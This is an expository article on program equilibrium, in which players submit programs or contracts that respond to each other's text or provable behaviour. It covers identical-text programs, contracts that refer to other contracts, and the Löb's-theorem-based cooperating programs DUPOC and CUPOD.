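All players submit the same text, even though they may have different roles. Each copy reads a built-in value, MY INDEX, to determine which player it is acting for.

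Suppose Row and Column agree that Row will cooperate half the time and Column always. Half the time both get 3, and the other half Row gets 4 and Column 0, so on average Row gets 3.5 and Column 1.5. Column would do better under mutual cooperation, but the unequal deal is still a program equilibrium, because if Column submits any other text, Row's program defects and Column gets at most 1.

The folk theorem generalizes this to any game with finitely many players and actions. It covers every set of average payoffs, one for each player, that meets two conditions:

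- The players can reach these payoffs by each choosing an action independently, with fixed probabilities.
- No player gets less than their minimax payoff.

Tennenholtz's theorem is that these are exactly the payoffs that program equilibria can produce.

Every such set of payoffs can arise in equilibrium, because under the general program a player who deviates alone gets at most her minimax payoff. Tennenholtz doesn't spell out why no equilibrium can give a player less than that, but it follows from the limits of his language, in which a program can test whether two players' texts are the same but can't check anything else about them. A player can therefore submit a text that nobody else is using, and the other programs will respond in the same way whatever it contains. If she writes it to play the best reply to that response, she gets at least her minimax payoff.

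Requiring players to choose independently does not change the payoffs they can reach in this prisoner's dilemma. Cooperating always lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 3, so average payoffs depend only on how often each player cooperates, not on whether they cooperate at the same time. The requirement does matter in other games. In one such game, two programmers each choose one of two file formats, and both get nothing if they choose differently. Format A gives the first programmer 2 and the second 1, and format B does the reverse. If both could follow a single coin toss, each would get 1.5 on average. But each program tosses its own coin, and the two tosses differ half the time, so each programmer gets 0.75 on average. This is the best equal payoff they can reach by choosing independently.

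Tennenholtz left such mixtures of programs for later study, but for two players, the folk theorem by Kalai and colleagues includes payoffs from coordinated random choices.

Real computers also store probabilities only approximately. Suppose Row is to get as much as she can while Column still gets 1, which requires her to cooperate exactly a third of the time. A computer with ten binary digits can store 341/1024 or 342/1024, but not a third. Row has to use the larger probability, because the smaller would leave Column with slightly less than 1 and a reason to submit a different program.

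The theorem covers only players who deviate alone. In a three-player game, if players 1 and 2 both submit new program texts, player 3's program punishes only player 1, because player 1's text is the first mismatch it finds. Even that punishment may fail, because it may require player 2's help. Barasz and colleagues cite a 2009 paper by Monderer and Tennenholtz on equilibria that also deter groups of players from deviating together.

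### What the program cannot enforce

A program of this kind carries out its own threat. If Row submits a different text, Column's program defects without Column having to decide whether to punish her or a judge having to decide whether she broke the agreement.

This matters most when punishing also hurts the punisher. Suppose the two firms from the duopoly submitted programs. To hold its rival to zero profit, a firm might have to produce 60 units, which would drive the price down to cost and leave it with no profit either. An owner who had only threatened to do this would probably decide against it when the time came, but a program she had submitted would do it anyway.

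In the prisoner's dilemma, the threat is the easy part. Column would want to defect against a player with a different text even if he were free to choose. The difficult part is the promise, because once the texts match and Row's program is going to cooperate, he would rather defect and get 4. For Row to rely on his program, three separate things must be true:

- The program responds to the texts as written, without a further decision by Column.
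- The text that Row's program reads is the text that the computer runs for Column.
- Column actually takes the action that his program selects.

The code handles only the first of these and can't guarantee that the text is genuine. Suppose Column displays the identical-text program but runs one that always defects. Row's program compares the displayed text with its own, finds a match and cooperates, so Column gets 4 and Row gets 0. This is the software equivalent of secretly changing a delegate's contract. A more careful comparison wouldn't help, because the displayed file is a perfect copy.

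Howard compared his programs with a gene imagined by biologists that gives its bearers a conspicuous label, such as a green beard, and also makes them kind to others with green beards. A mutant with the beard but without the kindness could exploit them. Howard argued that his programs are safe from such mutants because the programs' label is the code itself. That is true only if the code on display is the code that runs, since a program could otherwise display the cooperative code while running code that exploits its partner.

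Tennenholtz's model avoids the problem by giving both files to one computer, which compares them and then runs those same files. The players must then trust whoever operates the computer or be able to check what it is running.

Even a genuine program may not bind the player to its output. In Tennenholtz's model, the computer might only run the programs to determine which actions they select. Van der Hoek and colleagues interpret the DO command as a commitment to an action, but something outside the program must enforce that commitment.

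In the disk-space example, this depends on what the computer controls. If it sets the access permissions on both disks, Row's disk opens as soon as her program selects cooperation. If it only sends the programmers the result, Row can see that both programs selected cooperation and still keep her disk closed. Column can foresee this and will keep his closed too, so both get 1, as they would without any programs.

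A court could fill this gap by fining a player who doesn't do what her program selected, but it would have to see both the program's output and the player's action. If Row's program requires her to cooperate with probability one half and she defects, the court can't tell from her action whether she randomized fairly, or at all. The computer would have to make the random draw itself and record the result.

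*Commitment games with conditional information revelation* describes program equilibrium as an extreme example of both greater transparency and greater ability to commit. A player may have one without the other. For example, a company could publish all its code but remain free to ignore the output, or it could bind itself to a program that nobody else can read. In *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues note that even artificial agents would rarely have access to one another's source code, and they treat such access as a limiting case for studying players who know something about each other.

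### One renamed variable

The identical-text program has a serious weakness even if the computer is honest and controls both disks. Suppose Row and Column agree to submit a program that cooperates only with copies of itself, but each writes it separately in an ordinary programming language. Row stores the other player's text in a variable called "theirs", and Column calls that variable "other". The two programs are otherwise identical and follow the same rule, but each detects the difference in text and defects, so both players get 1 instead of 3.

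Adding a comment to one copy also prevents cooperation, although the computer ignores comments when it runs a program. Howard pointed out that a few extra spaces create a new type of program, which cooperates only with its own type. He added that people, too, are known to divide into groups over tiny differences. According to *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), a version in C++ and a version in Python would defect against each other. The programs of Howard and McAfee, who first had the idea, would not cooperate with each other either. LaVictoire and colleagues observe that Howard wrote his in BASIC, while McAfee used a formula from recursion theory, the mathematical study of what can be computed.

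The mismatch isn't an equilibrium, because either player could raise both payoffs from 1 to 3 by copying the other's text. But if both do this at the same time, they swap texts and still don't match.

Each way of writing the program supports its own equilibrium. If Column submits the version with "theirs", Row's best choice is to submit that version too, and the same is true of the version with "other". The players have no reason within the game to prefer either version. Suppose the program has ten places where a programmer might or might not leave a blank line. There are then 1,024 possible texts, and if each player picks one at random, they have a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching. Each gets about 1.002 on average, hardly more than if both always defected.

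The players therefore have to agree beforehand on the exact text of their program, down to the last space. No court has to enforce this agreement, because if Row expects Column to submit the agreed file, she gets 3 by submitting it too and at most 1 by submitting anything else. They could agree by email, or both use a file that somebody else has published. But they need some way of agreeing, since reading each other's code is not enough, and LaVictoire and colleagues count this as a drawback.

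With the general program, the players also have to agree on how to divide the gains. Row might prefer the text that gives her 3.5 and Column 1.5, while Column prefers the text that does the reverse. If each submits their favorite, the texts differ and both get 1.

### Accepting more than one text

One repair is to give the program a list of texts it will accept, but a player who does this alone can end up worse off. Suppose Row sees that Column is going to use the name "other", so she adds his text to her program's list. Her program now cooperates with his. But her text still doesn't match his, so his program defects and she gets 0 instead of 1.

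Two programs that use lists of accepted partners cooperate only if each lists the other. Howard noted that the self-recognition method could produce two different programs, P and Q, that cooperate with each other but not with copies of themselves. This also answers the objection to his model that two players with the same program are really one player, who has no dilemma to solve, since P and Q are different programs. But someone has to write them as a pair. Barasz and colleagues make the same criticism of lists, because the programmers have to choose the cooperating programs in advance and do all the reasoning about whom to trust.

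Howard also suggested comparing only the part of each program that plays the prisoner's dilemma. Two large programs written for different purposes could then cooperate if they shared that subroutine. This makes agreement easier, but the subroutines must still have identical text. Each player also needs to know that the other's program uses the subroutine and doesn't override its answer later, which comparing the subroutines can't show.

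Players care about whether the other program will cooperate, and its exact text is a poor guide to that. Van der Hoek and colleagues considered testing for the same behavior instead of the same text, but no general method can decide whether two arbitrary programs behave alike. Comparing texts character by character is crude, but a computer can always do it, and it never identifies a different program as a copy.

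## Legal contracts that refer to other contracts

The programs that Row and Column submit need a computer that both players trust and that controls both disks. Firms and governments usually have no such computer, but they have courts. A legal contract's terms can depend on those of another contract, much as a program can respond to another program's text.

### Price matching and tax exemptions

The most familiar example is a shop's promise to match its competitors' prices. Suppose two shops buy identical televisions for $300 each, and a hundred customers will each pay up to $500 for one. Customers go to the cheaper shop and split evenly if the prices are equal. If both shops charge $500, each sells 50 televisions and makes $10,000. A shop that cut its price to $450 would sell all 100 and make $15,000. But if its rival has promised to match, both shops sell 50 at $450, and each makes only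 $7,500. Kalai and colleagues cite two papers from 1986 for the general result that when all sellers make this promise, charging the monopoly price becomes a dominant choice.

A shop's promise to match a rival's prices looks generous to customers but can keep prices high. Szentes reviews the evidence in *Contractible Contracts in Common Agency Problems* (2015). Hess and Gerstner studied two supermarket chains in North Carolina in 1991 and found that after one adopted price matching, the chains coordinated their prices and shoppers were worse off. Most studies find no such effect when shops promise to beat a rival's price instead of matching it. Szentes concludes that the law should not allow contracts that depend on rivals' contracts, because they make collusion easier even if they don't always lead to it.

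Governments make similar commitments. *Definable and Contractible Contracts* (Peters and Szentes, 2009) gives the example of people who work in Pennsylvania but live in another state. They owe no Pennsylvania state tax if their home state has a reciprocal agreement with Pennsylvania. If the other state exempted Pennsylvanians unconditionally, Pennsylvania would have no reason to exempt that state's residents. Each state therefore wants to exempt only the residents of states with a reciprocal law. This makes the definition circular, because a reciprocal law is one that exempts the residents of states with a reciprocal law.

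### Conditions with two answers or none

The television example avoids this circularity because one shop posts a price and the other responds to it. If each shop instead promised to charge $500 if the other did and $300 otherwise, they could keep their promises by both charging $500 or both charging $300. The same ambiguity arises when two players each commit to matching the other. A court couldn't tell from the contracts which price the shops owed their customers. Peters and Szentes point out that an outside mediator would have to choose, which defeats the purpose of writing the contracts.

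Other pairs of promises can't both be kept, such as those of the two shops that each promise to be $50 cheaper than the other. Peters and Szentes add the example of two economists in the same department whose contracts each guarantee a higher salary than any colleague's.

Shops can avoid both problems by responding to a competitor's posted price rather than its final price. Suppose two shops post $500 and each promises to undercut the other's posted price by $50. Both then sell at $450, and their promises don't contradict each other.

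A promise to match a rival's posted price leaves a loophole. Suppose one shop posts $500 and makes this promise. The rival also posts $500 but promises to undercut the first shop by $50. The first shop sells at $500 and the rival at $450, so the rival gets every customer. The first shop's promise covers the rival's posted price but not the rival's rule for changing it. Szentes notes that studies of price matching usually have this limitation, which makes it unclear whether their conclusions apply to contracts more generally.

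To close the loophole, a contract has to respond to the whole other contract, including its rule for responding. In 1971 Nigel Howard (not the Howard who wrote the self-recognizing BASIC program) tried this with an endless hierarchy. At the lowest level a player chooses an action, and at each higher level the player chooses a response to the other player's rule on the level below. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the model was too complex to find many uses.

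### A table of commitments

Kalai and colleagues found a simpler solution. They list every commitment device each player could choose and specify which actions each pair of devices produces. Each pair produces exactly one outcome, so the commitments can't be ambiguous or contradictory.

The table below shows the divorcing couple's payoffs, taken from the prisoner's dilemma, with the wife's first. A flexible lawyer cooperates only with another flexible lawyer, and a tough lawyer is aggressive towards everyone.

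| Wife's choice | Husband: flexible lawyer | Husband: tough lawyer | Husband: no lawyer, cooperates | Husband: no lawyer, aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible lawyer | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Tough lawyer | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |
| No lawyer, cooperates | 0, 4 | 0, 4 | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| No lawyer, aggressive | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Hiring a flexible lawyer is weakly dominant for the wife, meaning that she gets at least as much from it as from any other choice, whatever the husband does, and more if he has hired one too. She doesn't have to guess what he will do, unlike a programmer who must guess the exact text of the other player's program.

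Mutual aggression is still an equilibrium, though. If the husband hires a tough lawyer, the wife gets 1 from either kind of lawyer, so she loses nothing by hiring a tough one.

The flexible lawyer's advantage also depends on there being few kinds of lawyer to choose from. Suppose the husband could hire a third kind, who cooperates only with tough lawyers. Against that lawyer, the wife would get 4 with a tough lawyer but only 1 with a flexible one.

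Kalai and colleagues call these devices voluntary because either spouse can still come without a lawyer. The lawyers cannot know beforehand how an unrepresented spouse will behave, so a flexible lawyer attacks even one who was going to cooperate.

### Sharing a random draw

Kalai and colleagues used devices like these to prove a folk theorem for every two-player game with finitely many actions. A single set of voluntary devices is enough to reach every feasible, individually rational payoff, including those from coordinated random choices that Tennenholtz's theorem leaves out.

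Players can get much higher payoffs by coordinating their choices than by choosing independently. Suppose two players each choose to fight or relinquish. If both fight, each gets 2. If only one fights, that player gets 10 and the other gets nothing. If neither fights, both get nothing. If they choose independently, the best equal payoff is 3⅛ each on average, which they get by each fighting with probability 5/8. If they could toss a coin to decide who fights, they would get 5 each on average. Kalai and colleagues report the same two figures for a slightly more complicated version of this game.

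Their devices create the coin toss without anyone to toss the coin. Each player submits three things:

- a plan, which here is to let a random number decide who fights
- a number between 0 and 1
- a fallback action, which here is to fight

If the plans are the same, the devices add the two numbers and drop any whole part. For example, 0.7 and 0.6 make 1.3, which becomes 0.3. Row fights if the result is below one half, and Column fights otherwise. If either player picks a number at random, every result is equally likely whatever number the other submits, so the other player can't change the odds. If the plans differ, both devices use their fallback actions, and a player who proposed a different plan gets at most 2.

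The loser of the draw gets nothing, but he would get 2 if he fought anyway. So the enforcer has to hold him to the result after he learns he has lost.

The numbers must also stay secret until both players have submitted them, or the second player could choose a number that wins. For a simpler draw, Kalai and colleagues suggest sealed envelopes, each containing a 1 or a 2, with the outcome depending on whether the numbers match. They also describe a public version, in which each player publishes a large number made by multiplying either two or three primes. Nobody else can practically work out how many primes were used, but the player can prove it later by revealing them.

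The fallback action must be secret too. In some games, a punishment works only if the other player can't predict it, so a device that could read the fallback in advance could avoid the punishment. Kalai and colleagues therefore don't allow the devices to respond to each other's fallbacks. Their theorem needs each player's plan, but not the whole device, to be visible.

### How a contract can refer to itself

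Peters and Szentes start with a general language for writing contracts and show that players can write a reciprocal contract in it. They object to solving the tax problem by adding a "reciprocal contract" to a list of possible contracts and declaring that two such contracts produce an exemption, since cooperation would then appear in the model only because its author had put it there.

Their method relies on code numbers, which logicians call Gödel codes:

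1. Give every possible text its own number. Computers do something similar when they store letters as numbers. The letters N and O have the codes 78 and 79, which can be combined as 78 × 256 + 79 = 20,047. Anyone who knows the system can turn 20,047 back into "NO".
2. Treat a contract as a rule that gives an action for each code number the other contract might have. Since every text has a number, the rule always gives an answer.
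3. Write a template with a blank in it: "Decode the number ____ and write that same number in the blank of the text you get. Cooperate if the other contract has the code number of the resulting text. Otherwise defect."
4. Work out the template's own code number, G, and write G in the blank.

The finished contract refers to itself, because decoding G gives the template, and writing G in the template's blank gives the finished contract. It therefore cooperates only if the other contract has the same code number.

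The template is necessary because a contract can't contain its own code number, just as Howard's BASIC program couldn't contain a complete copy of itself. With the letter codes above, a text's code number is always larger than any number written in the text.

If both players submit the finished contract, the equilibrium is the same as with the identical-text program, except that a court enforces it.

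Pennsylvania wants to exempt the residents of any state that exempts the residents of any state that exempts the residents of any state, and so on. The contract expresses this endless condition in a finite number of words. A state could also adopt the contract first without much risk, because it would grant no exemptions until another state adopted the same text.

### Contracts for different roles

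Szentes shows that two contracts can refer to each other even if their texts differ. The construction starts with two templates, each with blanks for two code numbers. Filling in the blanks with both templates' code numbers produces two contracts that each identify the other.

In his example, two firms sell slightly different goods to one customer. She values her favorite at $9 and the other at $8.50, but the firms don't know which is her favorite. They can produce the goods at no cost and must charge a whole number of dollars. If they just set prices, their joint profit is at most $2.

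Suppose the firms use contracts that refer to each other. The customer tells both firms which good she prefers, and her favorite then costs $9 and the other $10. If either firm submits a different contract, the other firm gives its good away for free. Neither firm gains by deviating, and together they earn $9. The customer pays exactly what the good is worth to her, so she gains nothing from the purchase.

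Peters and Szentes prove that when all players know each other's payoffs, such contracts can support an outcome if and only if every player gets at least their minimax payoff. Both this version of the theorem and its minimax payoff assume that players choose definite actions rather than randomize.

Contracts might seem able to punish a player more severely than this, because they can adapt the punishment to the exact contract she submitted. Suppose Row and Column each choose one of two file formats, and Row gets 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. If Column could see Row's choice before making his own, he could always choose the other format, leaving her with 0.

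Row can protect herself with a contract that commits her to whichever format Column's contract specifies in response to hers. His contract specifies exactly one format for her text, so hers specifies the same one, and she gets 1. Column therefore can't write a contract that mismatches every contract she might submit. Szentes proves a general version of this result. The punishment can depend on who broke the agreement, but adapting it to the contract that person used instead doesn't make it more severe.

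### When a contract gives away a secret

So far, each player has known everything about the game. When a player has private information, their choice of contract can reveal it, which sometimes helps.

Kalai and colleagues imagine a treasure buried in one of three places, each equally likely. One player lives at the first place and another at the second, and each knows only whether the treasure is buried where they live. Both must dig to get it out, and they can't talk. Without commitments, they can find it at most two-thirds of the time.

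Each player now chooses between two commitments. A stubborn player stays at home. A flexible player goes to the other's home if the other is stubborn, and to the third place if the other is flexible. If each player is stubborn when the treasure is at their own home and flexible otherwise, they always meet where the treasure is.

Revealing information can also make cooperation impossible. Peters and Szentes give an example in which Row knows which of two equally likely situations they are in and Column doesn't. In one situation, the payoffs are as follows, with Row's first:

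| | Column chooses X | Column chooses Y |
|---|---|---|
| Row chooses X | 3, 3 | −1, 4 |
| Row chooses Y | 0, 4 | 2, −1 |

In the other situation, X and Y swap roles. The players would like to both choose X in the first situation and both choose Y in the second, which would give them 3 each.

A mediator could arrange this by asking Row which situation it is and then telling both players what to do. Row has no reason to lie, because lying would give her 2 instead of 3. If Column refused to take part, he would have to choose without knowing the situation and would get 2.5 on average.

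With contracts, Row must submit a different text in each situation so that Column's contract can choose the right action. But Column could submit a contract that leaves his choice open, read Row's contract to learn the situation, and then decide. Row's most effective punishment is to choose X with probability 5/6 in the first situation and Y with probability 5/6 in the second. Even then, Column gets about 3.17, more than the 3 he would get by cooperating.

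The published version of Peters and Szentes's *Definable and Contractible Contracts* (2012) concludes that when the parties have private information, contracts generally support fewer outcomes than a central mediator could.

Other kinds of commitment can do better. In *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment*, Forges (2013) proves a folk theorem for players who commit after learning their private information. Celik and Peters, in *Reciprocal Relationships and Mechanism Design*, explain that her model and similar ones avoid infinite regress by restricting the contracts players can use. Her conditions appear to allow the outcome of 3 each, since Row can hold Column to 2.5 if he has to choose without learning the situation.

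Players could also keep their information secret until they know how the other side will use it. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* gives examples in which players can reach an efficient outcome if they can reveal information conditionally, but not if they can only reveal it unconditionally.

### With or without a delegate

Peters and Szentes contrast their approach with the earlier literature on delegation. Their model has no agent, because the contracts depend directly on one another. Players work out from the two texts what each of them must do, and the legal system provides a remedy if someone doesn't.

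As in the program game, Row has no delegate to bribe. She could still break her own contract, so the court must be able to see what she did and punish a breach heavily enough to deter her.

In Katz's model, principals still act through delegates, but the delegates' pay contracts can depend on one another. Katz calls the usual ban on such contracts an ad hoc restriction and proves a folk theorem without it. Unlike earlier folk theorems about delegates, his covers hidden actions, where a principal can't observe everything her delegate does. He also gives an example in which interdependent contracts support strictly more outcomes than independent ones.

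A simple contract for the prisoner's dilemma shows one advantage of interdependence. Suppose Row and Column each offer their delegate 0.2 for cooperating if the two contracts have the same text, and 0.2 for defecting if they don't. When the texts match, each delegate earns more by cooperating, whatever he expects the other to do. This removes a weakness of the matching contracts, which paid both delegates as much for defecting together as for cooperating together. The court's job is also easier, since it can settle each delegate's pay by comparing the contracts and checking what that delegate did, without knowing what the rival's delegate did.

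The contract doesn't prevent secret bribes, however, and it depends on exact wording, which the matching contracts did not.

These arrangements show that the choice of enforcer is separate from the choice of what a commitment responds to:

| Arrangement | What it responds to | What makes it hold |
|---|---|---|
| Matching pay contract | Both delegates' actions | A court |
| Pay contract that refers to another | The other contract's text and the delegate's own action | A court |
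| Contract that refers to another, with no delegate | The other contract's text | A court |
| Identical-text program | The other program's text | A computer that controls the actions |

### Whether a court should read the words or the meaning

Peters and Szentes admit that a judge would have no reason to read a contract as a rule about code numbers, and might never have heard of them. They reply that the contract can include instructions for calculating the numbers. A judge who followed those instructions would be comparing exact texts, as a computer does. Two states that wrote the same exemption in slightly different words would then have to tax each other's residents.

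People who can talk to each other can easily avoid differences in wording by signing a single document. Kalai and colleagues imagine a buyer and a seller in a real estate office full of possible contracts, where a sale takes place only if both sign the same one. They would be unlikely to pick the same contract without talking, but they probably would after a conversation. An ordinary signed agreement therefore already works like a pair of identical programs.

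This is harder for two legislatures that each write their own law. It also works poorly for competing shops, because meeting to agree on the wording of their price promises would make the collusion obvious.

A court could instead ask whether two contracts mean the same thing. In their 2009 version, Peters and Szentes claim that their language can express this test, so that Row's contract cooperates with any contract that follows the same rule as a model contract, even if the wording differs. But no contract can apply this test correctly to every text in the language. Suppose Row had one that did. Column could write a contract that follows the model's rule if Row's contract defects against it, and does the opposite if Row's contract cooperates. Row's contract would then fail the test either way, by defecting against a contract that follows the model's rule or cooperating with one that doesn't.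 The test might still work for a narrower set of contracts, such as a few standard forms.

A judge could use common sense instead of a formal test. Peters and Szentes say the purpose of the tax exemption is clear enough: both states should exempt each other's residents, and neither should gain by withdrawing. A judge going by this purpose could ignore differences in wording and also catch a law that only appears reciprocal.

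But reading for meaning can bring back the original ambiguity. Suppose each state's law exempts residents of any state with a "reciprocal" law but doesn't define "reciprocal" further. If both laws count as reciprocal, each state exempts the other's residents, which confirms that both are reciprocal. If neither counts, neither state exempts anyone, which confirms that neither is. The judge has to choose between these readings, which makes him the mediator that the contracts were supposed to replace. Each state would also have to predict his choice before passing its law.

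The judge doesn't have to be right every time. *Codes of Conduct, Private Information and Repeated Games* (Block and Levine, 2015) studies players who receive an unreliable signal of whether they are following the same code of conduct. The players cooperate if the signal indicates that they are, and defect otherwise. The same analysis applies to a judge who sometimes misreads a contract.

Suppose the judge wrongly rejects a genuine reciprocal contract with probability p, and correctly rejects a false one with probability q. With the payoffs from the prisoner's dilemma, a player gets 3 − 2p on average by submitting a genuine contract, and 4 − 3q by submitting a false one and defecting. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium if q is at least (1 + 2p)/3. If the judge rejects one genuine contract in ten, he must reject at least 40% of the false ones. Each player then gets 2.8 on average, compared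 with 3 if the judge never made a mistake.

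## Programs that respond to behaviour instead of text

A judge can interpret two contracts by their purpose rather than their exact wording, but a program that cooperates only with identical text will defect if a single variable is renamed. A program can instead respond to the other program's behaviour. It can search for a proof that the other program cooperates and defect if it finds none, or it can run the other program and see what it does.

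### Defecting unless there is a proof

Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, call the first kind of program DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". Each version has a number k that limits how long a proof it will consider. Given the other player's program, it does the following:

1. It goes through every text of up to k characters.
2. It checks whether each text is a valid proof that the other program will cooperate with it.
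3. It cooperates if it finds such a proof, and defects if it runs out of texts.

A proof here is a list of statements. Each one is an axiom or follows from earlier statements by fixed rules, so a computer can check the proof. The axioms and rules make up a proof system. A common choice is Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Every program has a code number, like the contracts of Peters and Szentes, so a statement about programs is also a statement about numbers.

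The limit matters even when the proof is simple. If Column submits a program that always cooperates, nobody could write the proof in ten characters, so Row's program would defect with k = 10. With k at a billion characters, or around 200,000 pages by Critch and colleagues' estimate, it would find the proof and cooperate.

No program can exploit DUPOC if the proof system proves only true statements, because DUPOC cooperates only when it has a proof that the other program will cooperate. Row can therefore get 1, 3 or 4 from submitting it, but never 0. If two copies cooperate with each other, they are also a program equilibrium, because if one player switches to a program that defects, the other player's copy defects too and the player who switched gets 1.

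Two copies of the program cooperate as long as k is large enough, though this isn't obvious. Row's program needs a proof that Column's will cooperate, which depends on Column's program finding a proof that Row's will cooperate. Such a proof would apparently have to show that one program finds a proof that the other finds a proof, and so on forever, which can't fit into k characters. Critch and colleagues asked around 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what the programs would do. After about five minutes of discussion in small groups, about 95% guessed that the search would fail and the programs would defect.

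### Löb's theorem

The reason is a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. Take any statement S. If a proof system can prove "if S has a proof, then S is true", then it can prove S itself. In symbols, □S means that S has a proof, and ⊢ means that the system proves whatever follows:

If ⊢ (□S → S), then ⊢ S.

The theorem holds for Peano arithmetic and for the usual systems that extend it.

Löb's theorem implies that a system that proves only true statements can't prove "if S has a proof, then S is true" for every S, even though each of these statements is true. For example, let S be "0 = 1". The statement "if 0 = 1 has a proof, then 0 = 1" amounts to saying that the system contains no contradiction, and a system that could prove this would also prove that 0 = 1. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, points out that this special case is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which implies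 that such a system can't prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent.

The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence that refers to itself, much like the self-referring contract. Call the sentence L, and let it be "if L has a proof, then S is true". Assume that the system can prove that S is true if S has a proof. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Suppose L has a proof. By checking that proof, the system can also prove that L has one. Those two facts together give a proof of S. So if L has a proof, S has a proof.
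2. By assumption, S is true if it has a proof. So if L has a proof, S is true.
3. Step 2 is exactly the sentence L, so the system has now proved L.
4. L therefore has a proof, and by step 2, S is true. The whole argument is a proof of S.

### Why the two programs cooperate

Let S be the statement "both programs cooperate", and suppose S had a short enough proof. Adding a line or so would turn it into a proof that Column's program cooperates. Row's program would find that proof and cooperate. Column's program would do the same, so S would be true.

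This reasoning needs only the two program texts, so the proof system can carry it out and prove "if S has a proof, then S is true". By Löb's theorem, it can also prove S. Both programs then find the proof they were looking for and cooperate.

The search need not fail, because neither program has to wait for the other to finish. Each one only looks through a list of texts, and the proof is on that list whether or not the other program has found it yet.

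LaVictoire and colleagues credit the result to Vladimir Slepnev, who proved it in an unpublished draft in 2012. They call the program FairBot and assume it can always find out whether a statement has a proof of any length. No computer can do that, so a usable program needs a limit such as k.

Critch published a version of Löb's theorem with such a limit in 2019. The statement now depends on k, for example "two copies of DUPOC with limit k cooperate". Call it S(k), and write □ₖ for "has a proof of at most k characters". In its simplest form, the theorem is:

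If ⊢ (for all k > k₁, □ₖS(k) → S(k)), then for some k₂, ⊢ (for all k > k₂, S(k)).

So the system has a single general proof that covers every large k. The proof has a fixed length, and applying it to a particular k adds little more than the digits of k, of which even a trillion has only 13. Once k is large enough, the proof fits within the limit and both programs find it.

Nobody has worked out how large k must be. Levine lists this as an open problem and suggests starting by finding the smallest k at which two particular programs cooperate, using a weak proof system. Until somebody has a figure, Row can't use the theorem to choose a limit.

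Other parts of the theory are now better established. Critch and colleagues had assumed that a proof system can verify a proof in a number of steps proportional to the proof's length. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) proved a weaker but still sufficient bound for one system based on Peano arithmetic. They wrote the argument in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. Language models wrote most of the 159,000 lines, but this doesn't make the result less reliable, because Lean checks every step.

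### The trusting program that defects

Critch and colleagues also studied the opposite program, CUPOD, short for "cooperate unless proof of defection". It searches for a proof that the other program will defect, and cooperates if it finds none. CUPOD never exploits the other program, because it defects only when it has proved that the other will too. But when k is large, two copies of CUPOD defect against each other.

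The argument is the same as before with the actions swapped. Let S be "both programs defect". If S had a short enough proof, both programs would find it and defect, so S would be true. By Löb's theorem, S has a proof.

Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both self-fulfilling predictions here, and the outcome depends on which one the programs try to prove. *In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy* concludes that a designer can't build a program's beliefs separately from its goals, and has to specify which self-fulfilling predictions the program should prefer.

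Critch and colleagues conjectured that DUPOC would defect against CUPOD while CUPOD cooperated, but they couldn't prove it. The programs look like mirror images, which suggests they should take opposite actions. But in a given proof system, a proof about one action might be longer than the matching proof about the other.

Duclaux and colleagues settled the question for their own system by making the symbols for the two actions interchangeable. Swapping the symbols throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length. It also turns everything DUPOC looks for into what CUPOD looks for, so their two searches must succeed or fail together. If both succeeded, DUPOC would cooperate while CUPOD defected, which is impossible because nobody can exploit DUPOC. Both searches therefore fail, and each program takes its default action. With a large k, the payoffs are:

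| | Column submits DUPOC | Column submits CUPOD |
|---|---|---|
| Row submits DUPOC | 3, 3 | 4, 0 |
| Row submits CUPOD | 0, 4 | 1, 1 |

If these were the only two programs, DUPOC would be a dominant choice for both players and would give them 3 each, compared with 1 each from the dominant choice in the original game.

Critch and colleagues think something similar could happen to institutions. Two organizations might cooperate mainly because neither understands the other well enough to predict that it will defect. If they opened their records to each other, each might conclude that the other was about to defect. Critch and colleagues suggest that such organizations adopt DUPOC-like policies before becoming more transparent. This is an analogy, since the theorem covers only reasoning that is sufficiently similar to a proof search.

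Even specialists can get these programs wrong. Critch and colleagues mark as easy an example in which a program defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, the other program defects". They say it cooperates with a program that always cooperates, but Duclaux and colleagues proved that, with a large k, it defects against everyone. In logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false, so a proof that the program defects would also prove "if I cooperate, the other program defects", which would make the program defect. By Löb's theorem, a proof that the program defects therefore exists.

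### Which programs count as alike

Renaming a variable doesn't stop two DUPOC programs from cooperating. The proof by LaVictoire and colleagues treats the programs as two separate texts and uses only what each one looks for. The programs can be written in different programming languages, and the players can use different proof systems. The programs still cooperate if both systems can prove everything that some common system proves, and Löb's theorem holds for that common system.

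DUPOC also cooperates with programs that follow other rules, such as one that cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, so does the other program". Critch and colleagues show that this program cooperates with its own copies and with DUPOC. They also give a version for programs that act at random, which cooperates with probability q if it can prove that the other program cooperates with at least that probability. With q = 0.95, two copies of this version both cooperate at least 90% of the time.

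But DUPOC doesn't respond to behaviour alone. Suppose Column's program does a long, pointless calculation before cooperating, and the shortest proof that it cooperates has more than k characters. Row's DUPOC program would defect against it, although it would cooperate with a simpler program that behaved the same way. Critch and colleagues consider this an advantage because it rewards players for writing programs that others can easily check, but it also means that DUPOC is not fully syntactically robust.

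The hardest proofs show that another search fails. For example, Duclaux and colleagues describe a program that defects if it can prove that its opponent is CUPOD, and otherwise cooperates. Against DUPOC it finds no such proof, so it cooperates. To cooperate in return, DUPOC needs a proof of at most k characters that a search through all texts of up to k characters finds nothing. Nobody knows whether a proof that short exists. They settled 69 of the 78 pairings among twelve programs. The other nine depend on questions of this kind.

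The same difficulty affects an attempt to improve on DUPOC. Against a program that always cooperates, DUPOC gets 3 when it could safely get 4. LaVictoire and colleagues think it should take the 4, because an opponent that cooperates unconditionally may not deserve any consideration. They compare such an opponent to a cold virus. The virus could mutate and put the infected person in hospital but almost certainly won't, so it is in effect cooperating, yet nobody would feel obliged to repay it by going out and infecting their friends.

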